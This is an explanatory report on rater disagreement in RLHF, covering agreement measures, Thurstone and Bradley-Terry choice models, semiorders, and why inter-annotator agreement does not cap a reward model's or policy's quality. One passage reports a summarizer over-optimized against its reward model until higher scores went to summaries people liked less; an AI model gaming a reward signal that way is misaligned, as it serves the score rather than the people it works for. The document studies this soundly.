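# Rater disagreement on near-tied responses and the limits of learning from human judgment

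## Comparing responses, measuring agreement, and the ceiling argument

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human raters' judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers rely on it where no answer key exists, as with summaries, advice, essays and long research reports. Raters, called "labelers" or "annotators" in much of the literature, often disagree. They tend to pick the same response when one is plainly better, and to split when the two are close.

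Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples, each a pair of summaries of a Reddit post. The first post came from someone planning a road trip across the United States. One summary asks whether to revisit childhood memories or go somewhere new, and the other asks the same thing but adds a question about the best route. Twenty-two raters compared them and split 11 to 11. The second post came from someone dating a married man. One summary contains the puzzling sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me". The other says clearly that the man is separated, that he still lives with his wife, and that none of the writer's friends support the relationship. All 22 raters chose the second summary.

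Gooding and Mansoor, who later train reward models on pairs with different levels of agreement, attribute the contrast to what they call the quality differential. The term used from here on is *quality gap*, meaning how much better one response is than the other, on whatever scale a study uses. A *near tie* is a pair whose quality gap is small or zero as far as raters can tell. The qualifier "as far as raters can tell" matters because the votes are the only evidence about the road-trip pair. Raters would split evenly if the two summaries were equally good, but also if half of them wanted the question about the route and half thought it clutter.

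### From comparisons to a reward model

The data come from showing a rater a *response pair*, two answers to the same prompt, and asking which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the question varies. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, offers a tie button. Lambert also reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the two answers were very close in content, so near ties do occur in ordinary use.

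Before training, developers commonly reduce the graded answers to a binary record of which response won, so the record is the same whether a rater was certain or only slightly preferred the winner.

The summaries about the road trip and the married man come from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project whose procedure is a good model of the whole method. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons. It then trained a *reward model*, which reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, the score. The training rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

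P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises toward 100% as A's score increases relative to the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the summaries raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last stage, the summarizing system writes new summaries and the reward model scores them. Further training then makes high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the system's original way of writing.

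Twenty-two votes on one pair is unusual. Stiennon and colleagues sent most pairs to a single rater, to get as many labels as possible for the money, and drew only 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. The data don't show disagreement on the remaining pairs, because a near tie with one vote looks the same as a clear win with one vote.

### Counting agreement

The *agreement rate* is the share of response pairs on which two independently chosen raters pick the same response. If two raters judge ten pairs and match on seven, the agreement rate is 70%. When raters must pick one of the two responses, choosing at random would produce a match half the time, so a rate of 50% is no better than chance.

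Chance-corrected measures move that starting point to zero. The most common is *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest possible gain over chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Taking chance as 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, which is the figure they report. A kappa of 0.43 sounds worse than 71% agreement, but here both describe the same result.

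Chance agreement can exceed 50%. Two raters who each pick the first response 90% of the time without reading anything would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and their kappa would be zero. Krippendorff's *alpha*, a related measure, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It can handle missing judgments and count a wide disagreement as worse than a narrow one. On simple two-way choices, alpha equals or nearly equals kappa, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures. For both measures, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

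Raters can agree and still be wrong, though. Some errors are *random noise*, which differs from rater to rater and cancels when you average. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, a single rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, while the most common answer among three raters matched it 77% of the time. Other errors come from *shared bias*, such as a preference for longer answers, which pushes most raters in the same direction and which averaging doesn't remove. Shared bias raises the agreement rate, so a high rate may reflect good judgment or just a common habit.

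The *majority preference* is the response that more than half of a large pool of raters would choose. It is hardly in doubt for the married-man pair, but the 22 votes on the road-trip pair do not show which response it is, or whether there is one at all.

### The argument that disagreement sets a limit

The ceiling argument starts from these agreement figures and ends with a forecast about AI. Spelled out, it runs:

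1. Two raters comparing the same responses agree about 70 to 75% of the time.
2. A model trained on raters' choices cannot agree with raters more often than they agree with one another.
3. A system trained to please that model therefore cannot improve past the point where raters stop agreeing.
4. In subjective work nothing but human judgment is available as a training signal, so progress there must stall.

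The opening premise is a reasonable description, but agreement rates can change. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed 72% of the time, and the experts who compared research reports agreed at almost the same rate. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which presents a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports that non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 63% to 75% after the instructions to raters were rewritten. The researchers on the summarization project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed together. Some disagreement that looks irreducible evidently comes from unclear instructions or careless reading.

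The claim that a model cannot beat its raters' agreement is older than RLHF. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made it the main hypothesis of a study of 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. Their annotators labelled single tweets as negative, neutral or positive rather than comparing them, but the same reasoning applies. They trained classifiers on increasing numbers of labels to see whether performance levelled off near the annotators' agreement. The Polish classifier peaked at an alpha of 0.536 after about 150,000 tweets, slightly below the annotators' 0.571, and more labels did not improve it. The English classifier was still short of its annotators' agreement after about 90,000 tweets. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that agreement approximates an upper bound on performance, and that paying for more labels is a waste once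 a classifier gets close to it.

Their own results only partly support that conclusion. Eleven of their datasets have both an agreement figure and a classifier. In seven of these, the classifier matched its test labels more often than two annotators matched each other, measured by plain accuracy. Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when one label is very common, and Mozetič and colleagues rightly distrust it here. But on alpha, which they prefer, the classifier still scores higher in five, though in one of those by only a thousandth. They answer that when alpha falls below about 0.4, agreement is too poor a guide to the difficulty of the task to serve as a limit. That may well be true, for instance of the German tweets, nearly all of which were labelled by two annotators of very different consistency. But it weakens the hypothesis to a bound that holds except where the annotation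 was bad.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the origin of the idea. They searched the language processing literature themselves and hired a professional search service to look for papers that state the limit and the sources those papers cite. They quote six explicit statements, some by prominent researchers, but none cites a source, and neither search found one. Read closely, two of the six are about measuring performance rather than the performance a machine can reach. Resnik and Lin write that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance", and Gale, Church and Yarowsky also start from what people can measure. Disagreement can limit how well we measure a system without limiting how well the system performs. Over the years, a sensible remark about measurement probably came to be treated as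 a law about machines.

They also collected 20 counterexamples, systems from six papers that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. One of the six papers concerns spotting deception in courtroom testimony, where people do barely better than chance and a simple program did significantly better. Whether a witness is lying does not depend on what the raters think, so there is no reason their confusion should limit the program's accuracy.

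Because the search was for exceptions, it doesn't show how common they are. Many of the comparisons also set a system's score on one measure against human agreement on another. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the exceptions are not noise because, among the 20 systems, higher agreement goes with higher scores. I would not use that correlation to refute the ceiling claim, because choosing only systems that beat their annotators produces some correlation by itself, since a system has to score high to beat a high agreement figure. Still, a few sound counterexamples are enough to refute a universal claim, and the lack of any source for this one also counts against it.

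Researchers still make the ceiling argument despite these objections. James advises against treating agreement as a hard ceiling, citing 2022 simulation work by Richie and colleagues. In the same year that James gave this advice, Lv and colleagues wrote that their experts' 71.4% agreement "acts as a practical upper bound" for any model trained on those preferences. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they took the small gap as a sign that most of its errors fall on ambiguous pairs. However, the two percentages measure different things. The 71.4% is how often one expert agreed with another, while the 65.7% is how often the model predicted the majority vote of three, which is steadier than a single vote. The team had also deliberately picked hard cases, keeping the two best reports for each question because a model learns less from an obvious mismatch. The same experts would have agreed more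 often on easier pairs, which would have raised the supposed upper bound.

### Two different ceilings

The argument conflates two claims that need separate treatment. One concerns a *ceiling on label prediction*, the highest accuracy any model can reach when scored against individual raters' choices. This ceiling certainly exists. For example, the 22 votes on the road-trip summaries were evenly split, so a model predicting which summary a rater picked will be right 11 times, however capable it is.

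The other concerns a *ceiling on output quality*, the level beyond which a system trained on raters' choices stops getting better. The first ceiling does not determine the second. A reward model has to give better responses higher scores often enough that training improves the system. It can do this without predicting every rater's vote, and if two summaries are equally good, failing to predict the vote between them does no harm.

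Raters in the summarization project agreed with one another less than three quarters of the time, yet they preferred the larger trained model's summaries to human-written ones in about 65% of comparisons, even after the team corrected for length. Lv and colleagues got a similar result when they used their 65.7%-accurate model to train a report-writing system, whose overall score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. AI judges gave those scores, so this is weaker evidence than human preference would be. Still, neither system stopped improving at anything resembling its raters' agreement rate, and it is hard to say what stopping at "72%" would mean for the quality of a summary.

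That refutes only the crudest form of the argument. Output quality can have a ceiling for other reasons, and Stiennon and colleagues reached one when they optimized an earlier version of their system too hard for high scores. Raters liked the summaries less and less, and eventually higher scores went to the summaries people liked less. Beating Reddit users' own summaries also doesn't show what happens once every response is good and the remaining differences are small.

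An average agreement rate doesn't show how many pairs have a clear majority preference. In a dataset of only the road-trip pair and the married-man pair, two raters drawn from the 22 would agree 48% of the time on the first and always on the second. That averages to 74%, which is in the usual range. If every pair in a dataset instead split 85 to 15, two raters would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), almost the same average. But every pair in this second dataset has a clear majority preference, and a few more votes per pair would usually reveal it. In the first dataset, the raters are unanimous on one pair and have no clear preference on the other.

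Real data seem to fall somewhere in between, with agreement that varies by the kind of pair. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained system, and about 80% when comparing a rough machine summary with a human one. If that pattern is general, raters provide a strong signal about large differences in quality and a weak one about small differences. The question is then whether a model can learn the large differences without learning the small ones, and whether missing the small ones matters.

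## Why models of choice predict disagreement on close pairs

Psychologists studied this pattern long before reward models existed. They asked people to compare weights, shades of gray and samples of handwriting, and found that people shown the same pair again often changed their choice. The mathematical models that came out of this work, including the Bradley-Terry formula, are still in use. They predict how often raters would agree if they shared one idea of quality but perceived it imperfectly, though finding out how raters of AI responses actually behave takes data.

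### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the earliest of these models in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that the value a person perceives in an item varies from one look to the next. A handwriting sample might seem rather good to a reader in the morning and ordinary in the afternoon. Over many looks, the perceived values form a bell curve around the sample's usual value. When the reader compares two samples, each sample's perceived value is a single draw from its own curve, and the reader picks the sample with the higher value.

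If the two curves are far apart, the better sample nearly always gets the higher draw. If they overlap heavily, the worse one often wins. As a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

S_A and S_B are the usual values of the two items, and σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of their curves. Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. The term r is the correlation between the two errors within one judgment. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both items, which makes r positive. The two errors then partly cancel, so the choice becomes more reliable.

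In the simplest case, the spreads are equal and r is zero. The reader then picks the better sample 64% of the time if the gap between the usual values is half a spread, 76% if it is one spread, and 92% if it is two.

How often raters agree on the better of two responses depends as much on how widely their perceptions of each response vary as on the gap in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considers three specimens, A, B and C, each better than the last. Perceptions of B vary 1.5 times as much as perceptions of A, and perceptions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. He sets the gap between B and C at 1.5 times the gap between A and B. People should pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons, because the variation in perception grows in proportion to the gap. By the same reasoning, two long research reports that differ a good deal in quality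 could split raters just as evenly as two short answers that differ only slightly.

### From the Bradley-Terry formula to an agreement rate

Reward models use the simpler formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with the same idea in a 1929 paper on chess. Each item has a positive number, its worth, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined worth, w_A / (w_A + w_B). A response with three times the worth of its rival wins 75% of the time.

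Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by w_A gives 1 / (1 + w_B/w_A). The score that a reward model produces is the logarithm of the worth. If d is A's score minus B's, then w_B/w_A equals e^−d, and the formula becomes the one from the previous section:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Bradley notes that this formula and Thurstone's simplest case give very similar results in practice.

The agreement rate follows in one step. If two raters judge the pair independently, both pick A with probability p × p, and both pick B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that they agree is the sum:

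Agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

At a gap of 1, for example, p is 0.73 and the agreement rate is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%.

| Quality gap (d) | Chance that a rater picks A, the higher-scoring response | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal scores) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 0.93 |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the gap between two responses grows. At a gap of 0.5, a rater picks the better response 62% of the time, but two raters agree only 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from coin-flipping without many votes.

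This is somewhat circular because the scores come from the votes. For a single pair, "the gap is small" is another way of saying that raters split. Thurstone acknowledged this, writing that he defined his scale in terms of how often people perceived each value. The model can be tested only when it covers several items. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so the model predicts that the gap between A and C is 2 and that A beats C 88% of the time, which raters could easily contradict.

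Bradley checks one such case, a taste test of four versions of the same product. Tasters made 372 comparisons covering five of the six possible pairs. Using three adjustable gaps, the model came within four votes of the actual count on each of those five pairs. It predicted that version 1 would beat version 2 in about 24 of 140 comparisons, and version 1 won 28. This is a modest test, because a model with three adjustable gaps has little room to miss five results. But Bradley also reports, from long experience with food and consumer testing, that the model usually fits well.

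### What a vote reveals about the size of the gap

The gap d has no natural unit. One point is the difference at which raters pick the better response 73% of the time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare Chinese paintings. The comparisons put the paintings in a consistent order, but on a scale with arbitrary units, so the team fixed the scale using paintings to which the experts had given similar ratings from 1 to 5.

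Close votes also measure the gap between two responses more precisely than lopsided votes, which show which response is better but only roughly by how much. In the Reddit examples from the previous section, the even split on the road-trip pair of summaries puts the gap within about 0.8 points of zero. The unanimous vote on the married-man pair probably means a gap above 2, but it can't show how far above, because raters would be unanimous about two times in three with a gap of 4 and almost every time with a gap of 8.

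For this reason, Thurstone gave near-even votes more weight than lopsided ones when he estimated the scale. Zhao and colleagues give close pairs less weight when they train a model on machine-made comparisons of paintings, because label noise affects those pairs more. The two choices are compatible. Thurstone had many judgments of each pair and wanted to know the size of the gap. Someone with only one noisy label per pair mostly wants to know which item is better, and on a close pair that label is not much better than a guess.

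### The same raters on wide and narrow gaps

Suppose five responses to one prompt have scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They form ten pairs: four with a gap of 1, three with a gap of 2, two with a gap of 3 and one with a gap of 4. If raters compare all ten, the table gives an average agreement rate of 76%. If they compare only the four pairs with a gap of 1, the rate falls to 61%. If they compare only the three pairs with a gap of 3 or more, it rises to 93%. The five responses and the raters' level of care are the same in all three cases.

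With the same responses, clearer instructions to raters might halve the noise in each judgment, which doubles every gap relative to the noise. The average over all ten pairs then rises from 76% to 90%, and even neighboring responses get 79%. So careful raters judging close pairs can produce almost the same agreement rate as careless raters judging a mixture.

An agreement rate therefore depends on both the raters and the pairs. A rate of 72% could mean that the raters were poor judges or that the responses were hard to separate, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs. Lv and colleagues, for instance, deliberately chose hard pairs.

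People who design exams know this effect as *restriction of range*. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the people who take it:

Reliability = variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance of error)

Suppose a university gives all its applicants an entrance exam. Their true ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the exam's errors have a standard deviation of 5, so its reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.80. The university then admits the strongest applicants and gives them a second exam with errors of the same size. The admitted students' true ability has a standard deviation of only 5, so reliability drops to 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.50. Because these students are more alike, the same errors make up more of the variation in their scores.

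Reliability concerns the spread of scores and an agreement rate counts matching choices, so the parallel isn't exact. But a fixed amount of noise lowers both more when the real differences are smaller. An examiner would not infer from the 0.50 that the students had stopped learning, or that nobody could tell a strong student from a weak one. The ceiling argument rests on a similar inference, from an agreement rate on one set of pairs to human judgment in general.

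### Luce's semiorders and differences too small to notice

In Thurstone's law and the Bradley-Terry formula, any difference between two responses, however small, affects the expected split of votes. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.1 gives a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. It would take around 1,600 votes to detect such a small lead with any confidence.

R. Duncan Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, proposed a theory in which some differences between options are too small for people to notice. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that economists had usually assumed people discriminate between options almost perfectly. In particular, economists assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Luce dropped that assumption.

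His example, which *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) retells, is of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person can't tell any cup from its neighbor and so has no preference between them. But they clearly prefer the first cup to the last, even though they are indifferent at each of the 400 steps between the two.

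A *semiorder* is a ranking that allows for this. Suzuki gives a later form of the rule, by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, in which a person prefers A to B only if A's value exceeds B's by more than a fixed amount. That amount corresponds to the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change a person can detect. Below it, the person is indifferent. A rater who has to choose anyway picks at random, and the recorded choice looks the same as a real preference.

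With a sharp threshold, the agreement rate jumps from 50% for every pair below the threshold to 100% for every pair above it, instead of climbing gradually. An average of 72% would then mean that raters saw a clear winner in 44% of pairs and chose at random in the other 56%.

No number of votes on a pair below the threshold would reveal which response is better, but comparisons with other items might. Suppose the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than 50 steps. They choose at random between cups 100 and 101. But they prefer cup 100 to cup 151, which is 51 steps away, and are indifferent between cups 101 and 151, which are 50 steps apart. Comparing both with cup 151 therefore reveals that cup 100 is better than cup 101. This method requires a fixed threshold and a third item in just the right place, so I would not expect it to work this neatly with essays, although a difference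 that nobody notices in a direct comparison can still affect other comparisons.

Real thresholds probably do vary. Thurstone thought the just noticeable difference existed only because people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next, which makes it a point on a smooth curve. He also conceded that people may not report very small perceived differences correctly, which is a step toward Luce's view. If thresholds differ between raters or from day to day, the pooled votes will rise smoothly with the gap even though each judgment has a sharp cutoff. In economics, Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* merges the 1956 theory with a probabilistic one that Luce published in 1959.

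Letting raters declare a tie helps separate indifference from a weak preference. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts this option, and one of their two methods for scoring the paintings was a version of the Bradley-Terry model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

### What the models assume, and what would count against them

The agreement table depends on two assumptions. One is that raters' errors are independent, meaning one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when raters share a bias. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters' preference for length adds two points to its score. Raters will agree 79% of the time, as they would if the longer answer were really two points better. If it is actually one point worse, it still comes out one point ahead, and 73% of raters will choose it. The scale therefore measures how attractive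 raters find a response, which may differ from how good it is.

The other assumption is that all raters judge on one quality scale. Thurstone first stated his law for a single observer who makes the same comparison many times. He thought the law could safely be extended to a group "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of an item. Bradley, drawing on his experience with taste tests, writes that when the model fits badly, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack. The extra question in the road-trip summary could be an element that divides raters in this way.

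A near tie and a clash of tastes can both produce an even vote, but they lead to different predictions about each rater. If the pair is a near tie on a shared scale, individual raters should find it hard and often change their answer when they see it again. The models predict that a rater will agree with their own earlier choice no more often than with a stranger's, which on an evenly split pair means half the time. It would be evidence against the models if half the raters picked A every time without hesitation and the other half did the same with B. Memory complicates the test, because a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it.

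Pooling votes can hide such a split, as in an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper that Bradley retells. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three different diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The pooled votes look like three near ties, with the diets winning 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons. But the first judge chose diet 1 once in ten comparisons, while the second chose it seven times in ten and liked it best. A disagreement this large would arise by chance in about one in 70 such experiments, though this figure is approximate because each judge made only 15 comparisons.

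For diets 1 and 3, the scores fitted to each judge separately imply that the first judge would repeat their own choice about 82% of the time and the second about 64%, but that the two would agree with each other only 29% of the time. Agreement can't be this low under a shared scale with independent errors, because both judges would choose diet 1 with the same probability p and would therefore agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The pooled scores put agreement on this pair at 51%, which looks like a near tie.

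The problem was discovered only because each judge made the same comparison several times and Bradley and Terry recorded who made each choice.

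## What an agreement rate does and does not cap

The second premise of the ceiling argument is that a model trained on raters' choices cannot match raters more often than they match one another. A short calculation can test this for raters drawn independently from one pool. It shows that the limit on how often a model can match raters is at least as high as their agreement rate, and can be higher.

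### The range of possible ceilings

The derivation that follows is this report's own, although the formula for agreement on a pair also appears, in terms of disagreement, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). Take a pair on which a share p of the pool prefers the more popular response, and call 2p − 1 the *lead*. An even split has a lead of 0, an 85–15 split has a lead of 0.7, and a unanimous pool has a lead of 1. The chance that two raters agree, p² + (1 − p)², can then be rewritten:

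Agreement on the pair = (1 + lead²) / 2

A model that knows the pool's preferences perfectly still doesn't know which rater comes next. The best it can do is predict the more popular response every time, which is right with probability p:

Best accuracy on the pair = (1 + lead) / 2

The formulas differ only in the square. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the best accuracy is never below the agreement rate. On the 85–15 pair, two raters agree 74.5% of the time, and the model is right 85% of the time. The model does better because it always picks the more popular response, while either rater may pick the other one.

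Averaging over a whole dataset with agreement rate A gives a range:

A ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The best accuracy equals the agreement rate, A, only if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It reaches its upper limit if the majority is the same size on every pair. When A is 73%, the best accuracy can range from 73%, where raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, to about 84%, where they split 84–16 on every pair.

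Lv and colleagues' experts agreed 71.4% of the time, so the maximum accuracy in predicting one expert's choice is between 71.4% and 83%. Their model predicted the majority vote of three experts, for which the maximum is between 71.4% and 92%.

The ceiling on overall accuracy can mislead, as two datasets with the same agreement rate show. In a *half-tied* dataset, half the pairs are exact ties and half have a quality gap of 4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Raters agree 50% of the time on the ties and 96% on the clear pairs, which averages to 73%. The best possible accuracy is 74% overall but 98% on the clear pairs. In an *evenly noisy* dataset, every pair has a gap of about 1.65. Raters again agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 84% on every pair.

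When raters disagree mostly on ties, the overall ceiling falls, but the clear pairs remain almost fully learnable because the raters' votes identify the better response in almost every one. A developer who saw only the 74% figure might wrongly conclude that the raters had little to teach.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't know who is voting. In the roast pork test from the previous section, the scores fitted to each judge imply that someone who knew which judge was tasting could predict the choice between diets 1 and 3 about 83% of the time, compared with 57% for someone who didn't know. Where raters have stable individual tastes, a personalized model can therefore exceed the accuracy ceiling calculated for the pool.

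### A simulation in which the model beats its annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the premise with simulated annotators. Each item was a single number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Annotators labeled each item positive or negative at random. The probability of each label depended on the number through the same S-shaped formula that Bradley-Terry applies to a quality gap. About two-thirds of the items were equivalent to a gap below 1, so most were close calls.

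Two annotators with identical standards each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the training labels and compared its test answers with each annotator's. They repeated this 100 times. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false positives and missed positives, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them. Kappa was about 0.16 between annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

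These results fit the range derived above. When chance agreement is 50% and the kappa between raters is κ, the highest kappa a model can reach is between κ and √κ, or 0.16 to 0.40 here. The ceiling calculated for these annotators is 0.35, so the model had learned practically everything it could from the labels.

In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues made the task harder. They varied how consistent the annotators were, gave them different thresholds for a positive label, and in some runs had the model choose its answers at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities. They also let the annotators use a second variable that was missing from the model. Statisticians call a model that lacks something it needs *misspecified*.

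The model beat the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight that it lost, it did not have access to the second variable, and in seven of those it also answered at random. In the eighth it always gave the likelier label, but the annotators had identical thresholds and were very consistent, and the hidden variable influenced them half as much as the visible one.

Simulated annotators who disagree only by chance are an easy case, and Richie and colleagues concede that the results may seem obvious. But the model still exceeded human agreement in one realistic simulation, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model was mildly misspecified. They suspect that people came to believe human agreement limits model performance partly because older language models were badly misspecified and usually fell short of it. A reward model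 has the same problem when raters checked whether a report's sources exist and it can't.

### Estimating the ceiling item by item

Enough votes on every item would give an exact ceiling on accuracy instead of a range, but datasets rarely have that many. The highest possible accuracy on an item is the share of people who would choose its most common label, and the ceiling is the average of these shares over all items.

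Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied this problem on GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts, each labelled with emotions by an average of only 3.4 annotators. If people are evenly divided between two labels for a text, three annotators will still all agree one time in four, and anyone who takes their votes at face value will conclude that the text is perfectly predictable. The lowest possible error on such a text is 50%, but the estimate from three votes averages only 25%.

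With the emotions grouped into seven categories, Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error at 26% from the raw votes and 39% after a standard correction for small samples. A widely used classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it appears to have much room to improve under the first estimate and none under the second. Across all the methods Inoshita tried, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share can't exceed 100%.

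Some of the disagreement also came from careless labelling, which better annotators would avoid. After allowing for that, Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. This conclusion applies only to these annotators, instructions and labels.

Inoshita also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that sets a minimum error based on how unpredictable the labels are. With many labels, this minimum is lower than the exact one and so less informative. Response pairs have only two options, so the two minimums are equal and the simple rule of one minus the larger share gives the same result.

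The same small-sample problem affects a published ceiling for design preferences. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers compare each pair of AI-generated posters, logos and similar images. The vote was 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues took the average share of votes for the more popular image, 74.1%, as the ceiling for a single rater.

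That is too high as a limit on predicting a designer's choice, because each designer's own vote helps decide which image counts as more popular. Five people flipping coins would score 69% on this measure, though nobody can correctly predict a coin flip more than half the time. The same vote counts give an agreement rate of 57.6%, and the bounds derived earlier put the ceiling between 58% and 70%.

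The vote splits roughly indicate where the designers fall in that range. If all their disagreement came from exact ties, about 27% of pairs should have split 4–1, compared with 39% if every pair were equally noisy. The actual 36% is closer to equal noise, so these designers probably had weak preferences on many pairs rather than firm preferences on a few and none on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues give a second ceiling, 76.7%, for a predictor that is always right on the 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and right half the time on the 3–2 pairs. But a 3–2 vote is poor evidence of a tie. If 70% of all designers preferred one image, a panel of five would still split 3–2 about 44% of the time.

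### How many votes a fine distinction takes

Learning that a pair is close takes far fewer votes than learning which response is slightly better. The table shows how many votes are needed for a 95% chance that the majority of votes cast matches the majority preference of the whole pool.

| Share of the pool preferring the more popular response | Quality gap (d) | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 3 |
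| 75% | 1.1 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.2 | about 270 |

Halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the share of votes in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of votes. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many votes. At 270 votes per pair, the 65,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization project would have covered about 240 pairs.

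A reward model can pool evidence across pairs, so it doesn't need 270 votes on one pair, which no developer buys anyway. Suppose raters slightly prefer summaries that name the people involved, choosing them 55% of the time over otherwise equal summaries without names. If one in a hundred of the 65,000 comparisons is of this kind, the dataset contains 650 such votes, each on a different pair. That is enough to establish the direction of the preference with better than 99% reliability, even though no single vote is much better than a coin flip. The model can then apply the preference to a new pair that nobody has rated.

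A model can also pool evidence when the same response appears in several comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis, includes a step that ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they win. The paper shows that reward improves according to the same law with noisy Bradley-Terry votes as with noise-free ones, provided the noise is independent from vote to vote.

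Pooling works only for differences that recur in a form the model can recognize. A wrong date in one summary may never appear again, but a model that can recognize factual errors in general will still learn from the vote on that summary. A model that can't will treat the vote as noise. A model can therefore learn fine distinctions that reflect a common property of the responses, but it will find it much harder to learn those that depend on one detail of one answer.

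### Noise conditions and the speed of learning

Learning theorists have worked out how much close cases slow a model's learning. Their strictest assumption, named after Pascal Massart, rules out close cases by requiring every item to have a lead of at least some fixed size. *Multiclass learning with margin* (2022) describes this as one label always having a probability "bounded away from coin flipping". Alexandre Tsybakov's milder condition allows close cases but requires them to become rare as the lead shrinks. For example, at most 10% of pairs might have a lead below 0.1, and at most 1% a lead below 0.01.

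These conditions affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling on label prediction. According to *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019), if the noise can take any form, the worst-case shortfall shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves it. Under Massart's condition, it can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so quadrupling them cuts it to a quarter. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, proved that some methods can learn even faster under Tsybakov's condition.

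Exact ties violate Massart's condition, but they can't add to the shortfall, because both predictions are equally good. They do waste labels, since half the votes in the half-tied dataset carry no information about quality, but the other half are enough for the model to learn which responses are clearly better. Pairs in which one response is only slightly better slow learning down, because the model can get them wrong and each vote reveals little.

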